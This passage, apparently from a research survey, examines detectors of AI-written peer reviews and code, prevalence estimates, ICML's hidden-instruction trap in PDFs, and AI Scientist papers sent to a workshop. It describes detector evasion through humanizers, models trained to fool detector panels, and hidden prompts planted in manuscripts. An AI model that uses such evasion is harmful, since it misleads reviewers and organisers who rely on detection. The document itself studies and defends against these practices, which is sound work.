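The third row of the table is harder to score because a person supplied the main points of each review. The model received these points, averaging 163 words, along with the paper, and wrote a review of about 679 words. Pangram labelled only 5.8% of these reviews "Mixed". An "AI" label therefore doesn't show that the reviewer had no opinion of their own.

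A reviewer's choice of model and prompt also affects the risk of being flagged. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by an open Qwen model. When the polishing prompt included the paper or a generous word limit, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content, models sometimes added new points. Pangram flagged around 20% of reviews from the loosest prompts, and some of these reviewers would have broken the rule without meaning to.

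Saha and colleagues trained a classifier specifically on peer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data included the models that polished them. When they left Qwen out of the training data, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished. A conference would have to retrain such a classifier whenever reviewers started using a new model.

Some reviewers may also run their text through a "humanizer", a program that paraphrases it to avoid detection. When fully generated reviews were humanized, Pangram labelled 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed". GPTZero still labelled 86.7% of them "AI", but humanizing raised its false-alarm rate on polished reviews from 3.0% to 65.6%. A reviewer who followed the rules but used a humanizer as a precaution would therefore have been much more likely to be accused.

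### Where the ideas and the words came from

*PeerPrism*, by Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues, separates the origin of a review's ideas from the origin of its wording. They had six models rewrite 674 human reviews, expand them, or merge them with AI-generated reviews of the same paper. In another version, a model reduced the human review to its main points, then wrote a new review from those points without access to the original wording.

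The table compares Anchor with Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT that examines only the probabilities of the words.

| Ideas | Wording | Version | Flagged by Anchor | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Original review | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Human | AI | Rewritten | 1.2% | 62.8% |
| Human | AI | New review from the human's points | 3.7% | 90.7% |
| Mixed | AI | Expanded | 18.1% | 74.0% |
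| Mixed | AI | Merged with four AI reviews | 41.2% | 81.3% |
| AI | AI | Fully generated | 88.9% | 89.3% |

These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives Fast-DetectGPT a rate of 25.8% on rewritten reviews, which the chart assigns to DetectGPT.

Anchor and Fast-DetectGPT appear equally good at catching fully generated reviews, but Anchor responds mostly to a review's ideas, while Fast-DetectGPT responds mostly to its wording. A conference that wants human judgement would therefore prefer Anchor, and one that bans model-written prose would prefer Fast-DetectGPT. This difference doesn't show up in a benchmark that contains only untouched human reviews and fully generated ones.

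Anchor can't always tell whether a review's ideas came from a person or a model. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o edit human reviews at four levels. At the strict threshold, Anchor flagged at most 1.9% of the reviews at each of the three lighter levels, but 60.8% of the most heavily edited. The heaviest edits also changed the reviews' meaning the most, so the model may have changed some of the ideas as well as the words.

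### Comparing reviews point by point

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, compare individual claims instead of whole reviews. A model splits the suspect review into claims and keeps only judgements, suggestions and questions. For each one, the detector finds the most similar claim in three AI-generated reviews that gave the paper the same score. It then averages these best matches over the review's *n* claims:

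*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxᵣ cos(*c*ᵢ, *r*)

Here *c*ᵢ is a claim in the suspect review and *r* is any claim in the AI reviews. If four claims have best matches of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, *S* is their average, 0.7. A classifier combines *S* with eight other measurements, including how predictable the wording is, and labels the review human, AI-refined or AI-generated.

The method works because AI reviews of the same paper tend to make the same points. The median of *S* was about 0.73 for AI-generated reviews and 0.64 for human ones, and it stayed near 0.64 after a model had refined the human reviews. Sadeghian and colleagues found a similar pattern with whole reviews, with an average similarity of 0.92 between AI reviews of a paper and 0.83 between human ones. They compared pairs of reviews from the same model, which may have inflated the 0.92 figure. Duarte and colleagues avoided this by comparing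 each AI review only with reviews from other models.

Neither study establishes why the models agree. One likely reason is that they all work from the same manuscript and have learned similar ideas of what a review should contain, while human reviewers draw on their own research and reading. That would fit the generic criticisms and missing references that Yu and colleagues noticed in GPT-4o's reviews.

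In a test with only human and AI-generated reviews, Sem-Detect caught 76% of the AI-generated ones at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. EditLens, the research model behind Pangram 3.0, caught 60.6% and Anchor 54.1%. The estimates for Sem-Detect and EditLens have uncertainties of 11 and 16 percentage points, so their order isn't certain. When the test also included AI-refined reviews, Sem-Detect labelled fewer than 3.5% of those and only 0.66% of the human reviews as AI-generated. But it labelled 35% of human reviews as AI-refined, which would make it useless for enforcing a complete ban on AI use.

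The signal should fail in several situations. If a paper has one glaring flaw, a careful person and a model will both mention it, so the person's review will look more like a model's. A model can also make unusual points if the prompt leads it away from the obvious ones. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that future models may have original insights as good as an expert's. Their detector was already weaker on unfamiliar models, catching 67% of AI reviews instead of 91%, and 65% when the prompts were also new.

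Detectors also give different results on real reviews. For a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, Sem-Detect labelled 5% of the reviews AI-generated and EditLens labelled 24%, which is close to Pangram's published estimate of 21% for the conference. Sem-Detect put many more reviews in the refined class than EditLens did. Nobody knows which labels are correct.

### Training on harder examples

In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) searched for prompts that defeat such detectors. They built a program that combines instructions for writing a review, such as choosing one result and considering other explanations for it. The program kept combinations that fooled detectors without lowering review quality. The resulting test set, PeerShift, contains 5,430 reviews in machine learning, the life sciences and the social sciences, divided equally among human-written, AI-rewritten and AI-generated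 reviews.

Sem-Detect, trained on its original machine-learning data, had a Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three classes) of 84.14% on its original test and 34.40% on PeerShift's machine-learning reviews. Random guessing among three equal classes would score about 33%.

Li and colleagues' detector, PeerReveal, also compares a review's claims with those in AI reviews of the same paper. Sem-Detect reduces the comparisons to a few averages, but PeerReveal passes all the claims to a neural network that learns which relationships matter. Trained on ordinary data from all three fields, it scored 70.52% on PeerShift.

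To get harder training examples, the researchers trained small models to write good reviews that a panel of detectors would not recognise as AI-generated. They also had a model rewrite human reviews in ways that misled the detectors. Adding 8,464 of these reviews to the 36,152 ordinary ones raised PeerReveal's score to 82.40%. It then labelled 91.4% of AI-generated reviews, 1.7% of human reviews and 8.4% of rewritten reviews as AI-generated.

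The harder examples may matter more than the comparison of claims. RoBERTa, an older language model given only the review's text, received the same extra training and detected 72.8% of AI-generated reviews at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 60.8% for PeerReveal. PeerReveal was better at separating all three classes. On the collections by Saha and colleagues and by Sadeghian and colleagues, its Macro-F1 was at most 1.2 percentage points above that of the better version of RoBERTa.

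PeerReveal did have a clear advantage on reviews from Google's Deep Review, an AI reviewing agent. It recognised all ten, while RoBERTa and Sem-Detect, both with the extra training, recognised three and two. Ten reviews are too few to establish that PeerReveal is better on such reviews. Li and colleagues also chose the final version of PeerReveal using reviews that they had generated in the same ways as PeerShift's, so it may do worse on reviews produced in other ways. Even when it wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews, it missed about half of the reviews from the models they had trained to evade detection.

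### Detectors on papers

Detectors have to rely on the text of an abstract because there is no set of comparable reviews to check it against. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four disciplines. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with large differences between disciplines.

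| Discipline, 2023–2025 | Originals flagged (Pangram / GPTZero) | Flagged after a model refined them (Pangram / GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% |

Karr and colleagues think the differences suggest that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. They found that scores rose with the share of long and academic words, which might put theologians at a disadvantage. But the detectors flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, which would be unlikely if their false-alarm rate were above about 4%. Most of the flags on recent theology abstracts therefore probably reflect the use of models or a change in how theologians write. The researchers had no record of how the theologians wrote the abstracts.

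After Gemini 3 Flash refined the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 80.1% of them and GPTZero flagged 48.5%. Karr and colleagues describe this refinement as a proxy for the kind of help that guidelines allow. But their prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Many venues would allow that, though not all.

NeurIPS got a very different result when it tested Pangram before rejecting 178 position papers for excessive AI use. The organisers had GPT-5.5 edit 100-word passages from ten papers written before ChatGPT in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the edits that their policy permitted. The prompts may explain much of the difference, since the lightest ones asked only for proofreading or small improvements in clarity. The test also used only ten passages for each kind of edit, so a detector that wrongly flags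 10% of such passages would still flag none of the ten about a third of the time.

Testing a whole paper gives some protection against such errors, because Pangram divides the paper into short passages and reports the share it flags. If a polished paper has 20 passages, each with a 3% chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false flags is less than one in a billion. But Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style could cause errors throughout a paper, so the risk for some authors may be much higher.

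Humanizers reduced the detectors' hit rates far more on abstracts than on reviews. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written and AI-refined abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of them. An author who used a model only to improve their prose, without humanizing the result, was thus more likely to be flagged than one who humanized a fully generated abstract. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so humanizing may have introduced errors.

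### Who faces false accusations

Early detectors often mistook non-native writers' English for a model's. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English-language exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-grade students. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as model-written and almost none of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

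The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable to a language model, probably because their writers had a smaller range of words and phrases. Two further experiments in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) support this explanation. Detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs.

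Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that its detector showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That would protect people who write full papers more than reviewers, since the reviews in Saha and colleagues' collection average only about 350 words.

The bias also depends on the detector. *Style as a Confound* compares academic texts by non-native writers before and after professional editors improved the English. For texts written before ChatGPT, editing lowered the false-alarm rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. A third, Binoculars, flagged almost none of the texts in either form, but in other tests it missed most model-written reviews. The study shows that polishing the English can raise or lower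 a detector's score, but it had no comparison group of native writers, so it doesn't measure the gap between native and non-native writers. It also tested no commercial detectors.

Pangram says it wrongly flags about one human-written text in 10,000, and GPTZero advertises a false-alarm rate below 1%. In independent tests, Pangram flagged none of the unassisted reviews or older abstracts, which is compatible with its claim. GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts but 1% of the reviews. However, finding no flags among 306 abstracts rules out only rates above about 1%, and confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 human texts without a flag. Saha and colleagues also point out that the detectors may have seen the old reviews in training.

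None of these tests of commercial detectors gives separate results for non-native writers, so they don't show whether the gap from 2023 has closed. The companies' figures also apply only to people who wrote without a model. Pangram's false-alarm rate on reviews that a model had polished was 3.1%, about 300 times the rate it advertises for human writing, and Saha and colleagues found similar problems with reviews that a model had translated. Researchers working in a second language have the most reason to use a model for polishing or translation, so they may face more false accusations even if a detector flags their unaided English no more often than that of native speakers.

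A conference can detect model-written reviews without judging their style by hiding an instruction in the manuscript, for example in white text, that tells a model to begin its review with a chosen phrase. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress describes a statistical test for such phrases that limits the chance of making even one false accusation across all reviews, whatever the reviewers' writing style. The method can catch only reviewers who give the manuscript file to a model. It would not flag someone who pastes in a finished review for polishing, as a policy that allows only polishing requires. It would also miss someone who copies out the paper's text without the hidden instruction and has a model write the whole review.

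## Counting model-written reviews and code in live use

A detector can show roughly how many reviews models write even if it is too unreliable to support an accusation against one reviewer, because estimating the total doesn't require knowing which reviews they wrote.

### Estimating a share without identifying any item

Suppose people use a certain adjective in 0.1% of their sentences and models use it in 1%. Researchers then find it in 0.28% of the sentences in a conference's reviews. If models wrote a share α of those sentences, then

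0.28% = (1 − α) × 0.1% + α × 1%

and α = (0.28 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.2, or 20%.

The adjective would be almost useless for identifying individual model-written sentences, because 99% of them don't contain it, and a sentence that does contain it still has a 29% chance of being human-written. But in 100,000 sentences it should appear about 280 times, give or take 17, and an error of 17 changes the estimated share of model-written sentences by only about two percentage points.

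Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this idea to all non-technical adjectives at once:

1. They collected reviews that people wrote for ICLR before ChatGPT, and had a model write reviews from the conference's own instructions.
2. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each collection.
3. From these counts, they calculated how probable any new sentence's adjectives would be if a person had written it, *P*(*x*), and if a model had, *Q*(*x*).
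4. For a new set of reviews, they found the value of α that made all the sentences together most probable, by maximising Σ log((1 − α)*P*(*x*ᵢ) + α*Q*(*x*ᵢ)).

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and model-written reviews in which the model-written share ranged from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 for the robotics conference CoRL. On the ICLR mixtures, the best detector that classifies items one at a time was off by up to 6.2 points.

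### What can break the estimate

The calculation assumes that people still write as they did before ChatGPT, and that the models reviewers use write like the one that produced the text in the researchers' reference collection. The table shows how the worked example changes when either assumption fails.

| What really happens | True share | Observed rate | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates are as assumed | 20% | 0.28% | 20% |
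| People's own rate rises to 0.15% | 20% | 0.32% | 24% |
| People's own rate rises to 0.15% | 0% | 0.15% | 6% |
| Reviewers' models use the adjective at 0.5% | 20% | 0.18% | 9% |

People might well start using a word more often after reading it in model-written text. Tracking many adjectives protects against a change in how often people use one of them, but not against a general drift in style. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that new topics, a different mix of native and non-native speakers, or other models could distort their results.

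The method's estimates for reviews from before ChatGPT show roughly how large such errors are. The true share was zero, but the method estimated 1.6% for ICLR 2023, 1.9% for NeurIPS 2022 and 2.4% for CoRL 2022. A year later, the ICLR estimate was 10.6%. "Meticulous" had become almost 35 times as common, which is hard to explain by ordinary changes in how people write.

The calculation also treats every sentence as either human or model-written, so Liang and colleagues tested it on reviews that were partly both. The estimate barely rose when ChatGPT only corrected typos and grammar, but the method counted nearly all of a review as model-written when ChatGPT had expanded it from a person's outline. The estimates therefore measure who supplied the wording, and a reviewer who reached every judgement alone can still raise them by having a model write the text.

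### Estimates for peer review

For the first conferences after ChatGPT's release, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had written or substantially changed 6.5% of the review text at CoRL 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They had no earlier EMNLP reviews as a control, so part of the EMNLP figure could reflect the field's own vocabulary. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature portfolio showed no significant rise. At the conferences, the share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and in reviews from people who replied less to authors. That pattern fits reviewers using a model to save time, though hurried people may also write differently without one.

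Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, classified whole reviews instead. They trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on imitations by a DeepSeek model, then applied it to reviews from later years. It flagged 7.3% of a sample of ICLR reviews for 2024 and 20.0% for 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, it flagged 1 of 287 reviews from 2023, 1.7% of those from 2024 and 12.3% of those from 2025, with the steepest rise in late 2024. The journal's 2025 figure comes from 406 reviews, so sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 9% to 16%.

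The equation for the adjective also describes a detector. If *h* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of reviews flagged is α*h* + (1 − α)*f*, so

α = (share flagged − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Shen and Wang's detector seems to have a very low false-alarm rate. It flagged only 2 of 3,824 reviews for ICLR 2022 and 2023, all written before ChatGPT's release. Its hit rate on model-written reviews that people actually submitted is unknown. It classified every review from its training year correctly, but the model-written ones all came from one model and one prompt. If it caught only 70% of the model-written reviews for ICLR 2025, the 20% it flagged would mean a true share of about 29%.

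Shen and Wang's 7.3% and Liang and colleagues' 10.6% for ICLR 2024 could both be right, because the first is a share of reviews and the second is a share of sentences. A few model-written paragraphs in a review add to the share of sentences but don't necessarily add to the share of reviews.

In November 2025 the detection company Pangram screened the reviews for ICLR 2026, after a researcher offered a reward for such an analysis. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that its detector classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* gives the total as 75,800 reviews. As a control, Pangram ran the same detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and the detector classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

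| Study | Reviews | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Four conferences, 2023–2024 | Sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed | 6.5–16.9% |
| Shen and Wang | ICLR 2025 | Reviews that resemble a model's | 20.0% |
| Shen and Wang | *Nature Communications*, 2025 | Reviews that resemble a model's | 12.3% |
| Emi | ICLR 2026 | Reviews labelled fully AI-generated | 21% |

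All three studies found a large rise from almost nothing, which is strong evidence that reviewers have started using models. The figures are less useful for measuring how fast that use grew. The ICLR figures of 20% and then 21% come from two detectors with different hit rates, so they can't show whether growth had stopped, and nobody has published results from one detector for both years.

### What mixed authorship does to the 21%

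Pangram sells the detector it used, but the main problem with the 21% figure is how the detector treats reviews that a person partly wrote, rather than its false-alarm rate on unaided writing. Saha and colleagues argue that the figure probably includes many such reviews. In their tests, a later version of the detector labeled reviews "AI" almost as often when a model had expanded a person's main points (93%) as when a model had written the whole review (at least 97%). The detector would label about 21% of ICLR's reviews "AI" if models wrote 21.6% from scratch and expanded none, or if they wrote 10% from scratch and expanded 12% from reviewers' own points, so its result cannot show which happened.

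Expansion seems to be common. In the anonymous survey that Dudík and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, 22.8% of reviewers with permission for limited model use reported having a model expand their notes into full text, and 16.2% reported having one draft an outline or parts of the review. Polishing adds much less to the total. If reviewers had polished 30% of all reviews, a 3% error rate on those would add about one percentage point.

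Papers got higher scores in reviews with more AI involvement. Emi takes this as evidence that reviewers let models do more than the wording, because the scores would be equal if models had only rephrased people's opinions. But people who use models may also be more generous reviewers. ICML avoided that problem by randomly assigning some willing reviewers to either a ban on models or limited use. When reviewers from both groups judged the same paper, their average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. However, the ban only partly changed behaviour, so the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about half a point among the reviewers whose behaviour did change.

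ICLR's organisers treated detector results more cautiously than headline writers did. According to ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 review process, they ran two detectors on all reviews and told the area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely model-written. The area chairs treated a flag as one sign of a poor review, and it carried no automatic penalty. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms but also catches fewer model-written reviews, and it would not exclude reviews that a model had expanded if both detectors respond to wording. A detector that responds to ideas might give a very different total. Duarte and colleagues' detector, which is of this kind, labelled only 5% of a sample of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated.

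### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML did not use a detector of this kind to enforce its rules in 2026. It had two policies, one that banned models from reviewing altogether and another that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers checked compliance with the ban:

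1. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.
2. They hid an instruction in the PDF, which a person would not see, telling a model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

The organisers flagged 795 reviews for model use, about 1% of all those submitted. They came from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. The organisers deleted these reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged, and deleted everything those people had written.

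The conference also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. ICML requires every paper to have a nominated, qualified "reciprocal reviewer", normally one of its authors, and warns that it may reject the papers of reviewers who fail in their duties. The 497 papers belonged to 398 of the 506 reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. The organisers' first announcement linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers, and they corrected it eight days later.

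The rejections also affected co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the reviews. Some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews. The organisers warned that area chairs might need to find new reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues state that they judged only whether the reviewer had used a model at some point, not the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions.

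### Limiting false accusations across thousands of reviews

Rejecting papers on this scale requires a very low risk of error. ICML had about 53,000 reviews under the ban. If people had written all of them unaided, Pangram's advertised false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce about five false accusations. Organisers therefore need to control the **family-wise error rate**, the chance of making at least one false accusation across all the reviews.

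Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method that ICML adapted. It works because the organisers choose the phrase at random, without reference to the reviewer. Suppose the list has *W* phrases and a human-written review happens to contain *k* of them. However strange the reviewer's style, the chance that the organisers drew one of those *k* phrases for that paper is *k*/*W*. Adding up the chances for all the reviews gives a limit on the family-wise error rate:

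P(at least one false accusation) ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ / *W*

One of their lists contained 109,989 invented citations, each a surname and a year. If 10,000 human-written reviews happened to contain 100 of these citations between them, the chance of even one false accusation would be at most 100/109,989, or about 0.09%.

The usual way to control such errors, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. With a total risk of 0.1% and 10,000 reviews, each review is allowed a risk of one in 10 million. But a review with just one listed citation already has a risk of one in 109,989, so the test could never flag anyone. Rao and colleagues instead count the listed phrases that actually appear in each review. Most reviews contain none and add nothing to the total risk. If the total is still too high, the method drops the reviews with the most listed phrases, or the phrases that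 appear in the most reviews, before checking which phrase belongs to which paper. This may miss some violators, but it keeps the total risk within the permitted limit.

The guarantee also held in practice. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, an abstract for the Peer Review Congress, Rao, Kumar and colleagues report no false accusations in tests on 28,028 ICLR reviews from 2021 and 10,022 from 2024.

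ICML's use of two phrases made coincidental matches much rarer. A list of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.5 billion possible pairs. Suppose every human-written review contained eight listed phrases, which form 28 pairs. The chance that one review contained the pair assigned to its paper would be about one in 500 million, and the chance of at least one such match among 53,000 reviews would be about one in 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated a chance of one in 10,000, based on the reviews they received.

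The guarantee covers only coincidental matches, and a match does not show how much of a review the model wrote. A reviewer who wrote a review alone, then gave a chatbot the paper and the draft to improve the English, might also submit the two phrases. ICML's complete ban made this a violation too, but a conference that permits polishing could not treat every match as a violation.

### Why the trap gives a lower bound

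ICML's trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. It caught reviewers only if they gave the PDF to a model, the model followed the hidden instruction, and they left both phrases in the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Correcting for an 80% success rate would raise the share only to about 1.9%.

Other kinds of use probably account for most of what the trap missed. Of the reviewers in Dudík and colleagues' survey who had used a model, 66.5% used it to understand the paper and 73.8% to edit their own text. Neither use would usually put the trap's phrases in the review, especially if the reviewer pasted only a draft into the chatbot. The trap was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, so careful violators could avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only "the most egregious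 and careless uses".

Dudík and colleagues compare the trap with their survey and with Pangram's results for a sample of reviews. The Pangram figures below come from reviewers whom ICML randomly assigned to a policy.

| Measure | Models banned | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contained both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
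| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Where ICML allowed limited use, more reviewers reported using a model than Pangram's results suggest. This makes sense because a model that only explains a paper leaves no trace in the review's wording. Under the ban, fewer reviewers reported using a model than Pangram's results suggest. Some may have been unwilling to admit a violation even anonymously, and others may not have answered the survey. The ban also excused accidental use of a model through ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, which Pangram might detect and a reviewer might not report. False alarms on unaided writing are unlikely to explain so large a gap, unless reviewers' own style has changed considerably since Pangram tested its detector on reviews from 2022.

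The true rate of violations at ICML is therefore uncertain, but based on the survey, it is very likely many times the 1.5% that the trap caught. Pangram's results suggest that the ban had some effect, since they imply that reviewers under the ban used models less.

### Estimating the share of public code

Software projects have no equivalent of ICML's trap in these studies, so researchers have had to infer model use from the code itself. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise model-written Python functions. Their examples of human code were mostly functions from 2018. They had one model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description, so that both functions in a pair did the same job. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.964 on functions it had not seen.

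They then applied it to public contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The version published in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub, the research institute that led the study, dates this figure to early 2025 and puts the 2022 figure at 5%. For December 2024, the earlier version estimated 30.1% for the United States, 24.3% for Germany, 23.2% for France, 21.6% for India, 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. Many Chinese programmers use a different site, Gitee, so the figure for China may not represent the country well.

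The timing supports the estimate. The American share was about zero in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A classifier that responded only to gradual changes in programming style would not produce jumps at those dates. The exact level is less certain, because code detectors often lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of code, and the proportion of model-written code that the classifier catches may have changed as developers moved to newer models. The estimate covers only Python code that developers chose to publish. It is nearly two years old, so the current share is probably higher.

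Another study shows that an inferred trend can be badly wrong. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran existing detectors on eight active projects, including the data-analysis library Pandas, from October 2021 to October 2025. The share of code that the detectors flagged fell over that period, even though surveys and company reports show that developers were using models far more.

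A drop in false alarms could explain the fall. Suppose a detector catches 40% of model-written code, and its false-alarm rate on a project drops from 20% to 15% because the project's human-written code changes. If the model-written share rises from 0% to 5% over the same period, the share of code flagged still falls from 20% to about 16%. Ji and colleagues found that most of the flagged code was in test cases, which are often repetitive and therefore predictable whoever writes them. They had no labelled code from these projects to measure either rate, and they describe all their results as indirect evidence.

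### What developers declare

Researchers can find model-written code without using a detector by looking for code that developers attribute to a model. Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), in *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by GitHub Copilot" and collected 613 pieces of code labelled this way from 586 projects. Some comments only named the tool, while others included the prompt or a note on the code's quality.

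In the same study's survey of 111 developers, 76.6% said they always or sometimes declare model-written code, and 23.4% said they never do. Developers who declare it usually want to be able to find the code again for review and debugging, or feel an ethical duty to be open. Those who never declare it often say they have changed the code too much for a declaration to make sense, or that using a model is no different from using documentation or an online forum.

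The 76.6% is a share of developers, not of model-written code, and a developer who declares one use in fifty still belongs in the "sometimes" group. Declarations are probably much rarer than the survey answers might suggest, since few pull requests include one even in scientific projects that ask for disclosure.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched more widely for comments that credited any of 11 tools, in code up to the end of 2025. After removing irrelevant matches, such as comments on programs that only send requests to ChatGPT, they had 19,816 files from 12,749 commits. When they checked samples by hand, 85% to 88% of the files their filters had accepted involved model-written code.

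Their study compares code that developers declared as model-written with older code of similar length from the same projects. Across more than 50 measures, including complexity and style, the differences were much smaller than in earlier laboratory studies. Model-written code in real projects may therefore be harder to recognise than code from a benchmark, though developers who declare their use of a model may also be unusually careful with what it writes. The study does not estimate how common model-written code is, because its search misses code that developers didn't declare.

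Declared use is far lower than inferred use. Mao and colleagues' 12,749 commits would make up only about 0.04% of the commits in the *Science* study, whose classifier attributed 29% of recent Python functions from the United States to AI. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts commits in many languages and the other counts Python functions. Mao and colleagues' search also missed declarations with different wording and any made outside the code, such as in a pull request. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so most developers who publish model-written code probably do not label it in the code.

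Declared code could still make the inferred figures more reliable. Researchers could run a classifier on it to measure the hit rate for code from real projects, and run the same classifier on code from before 2021 to measure the false-alarm rate. They could then correct the share of flagged code with the same formula that applies to reviews. The correction would be accurate only if declared code resembled undeclared model-written code. It may not, because Kashif and colleagues' survey found that developers are less likely to declare code that they have heavily changed.

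## What happened when model-made papers and pull requests went to reviewers

Classifiers and declarations show that a lot of model-written work reaches conferences and software projects, but not how reviewers respond to it. Some developers of AI research systems have tested reviewers' responses by submitting their systems' papers for review. Other evidence comes from invented references, which a reviewer can check without guessing who wrote the paper, and from pull requests that coding agents open on GitHub.

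### Three papers at a workshop

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes submitting three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, which reviewed 43 papers in all. Reviewers knew that some papers were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing papers that might be AI-generated.

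One of the three model-made papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short of the standard for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed in advance. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers never carried out the final meta-review, at which they could still have rejected the paper.

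The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. The AI Scientist's result is therefore no better than expected from three ordinary submissions, though three papers are too few to show that it is worse.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team picked three of about 40 ideas the system produced, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the text, code or results. Because the team selected what to submit, the trial shows that the system could produce a paper good enough for this workshop, but not how often it would do so.

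The trial did not measure whether reviewers could tell that a paper was AI-generated, since a reviewer could have guessed correctly and still recommended acceptance. The team published two of the successful paper's three reviews, and neither mentions that an AI system might have written it.

The submitted papers came from models available in early 2025. Lu and colleagues list o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the system's components, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models after the workshop's reviews. The team's automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models, so a system built on December 2026 models would probably do better.

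### Faults in the successful paper

The paper reported that training a neural network with a penalty on abrupt changes in its internal representations did not make it better at combining familiar parts in new ways. Yamada and colleagues then examined the paper and its code, and found several faults.

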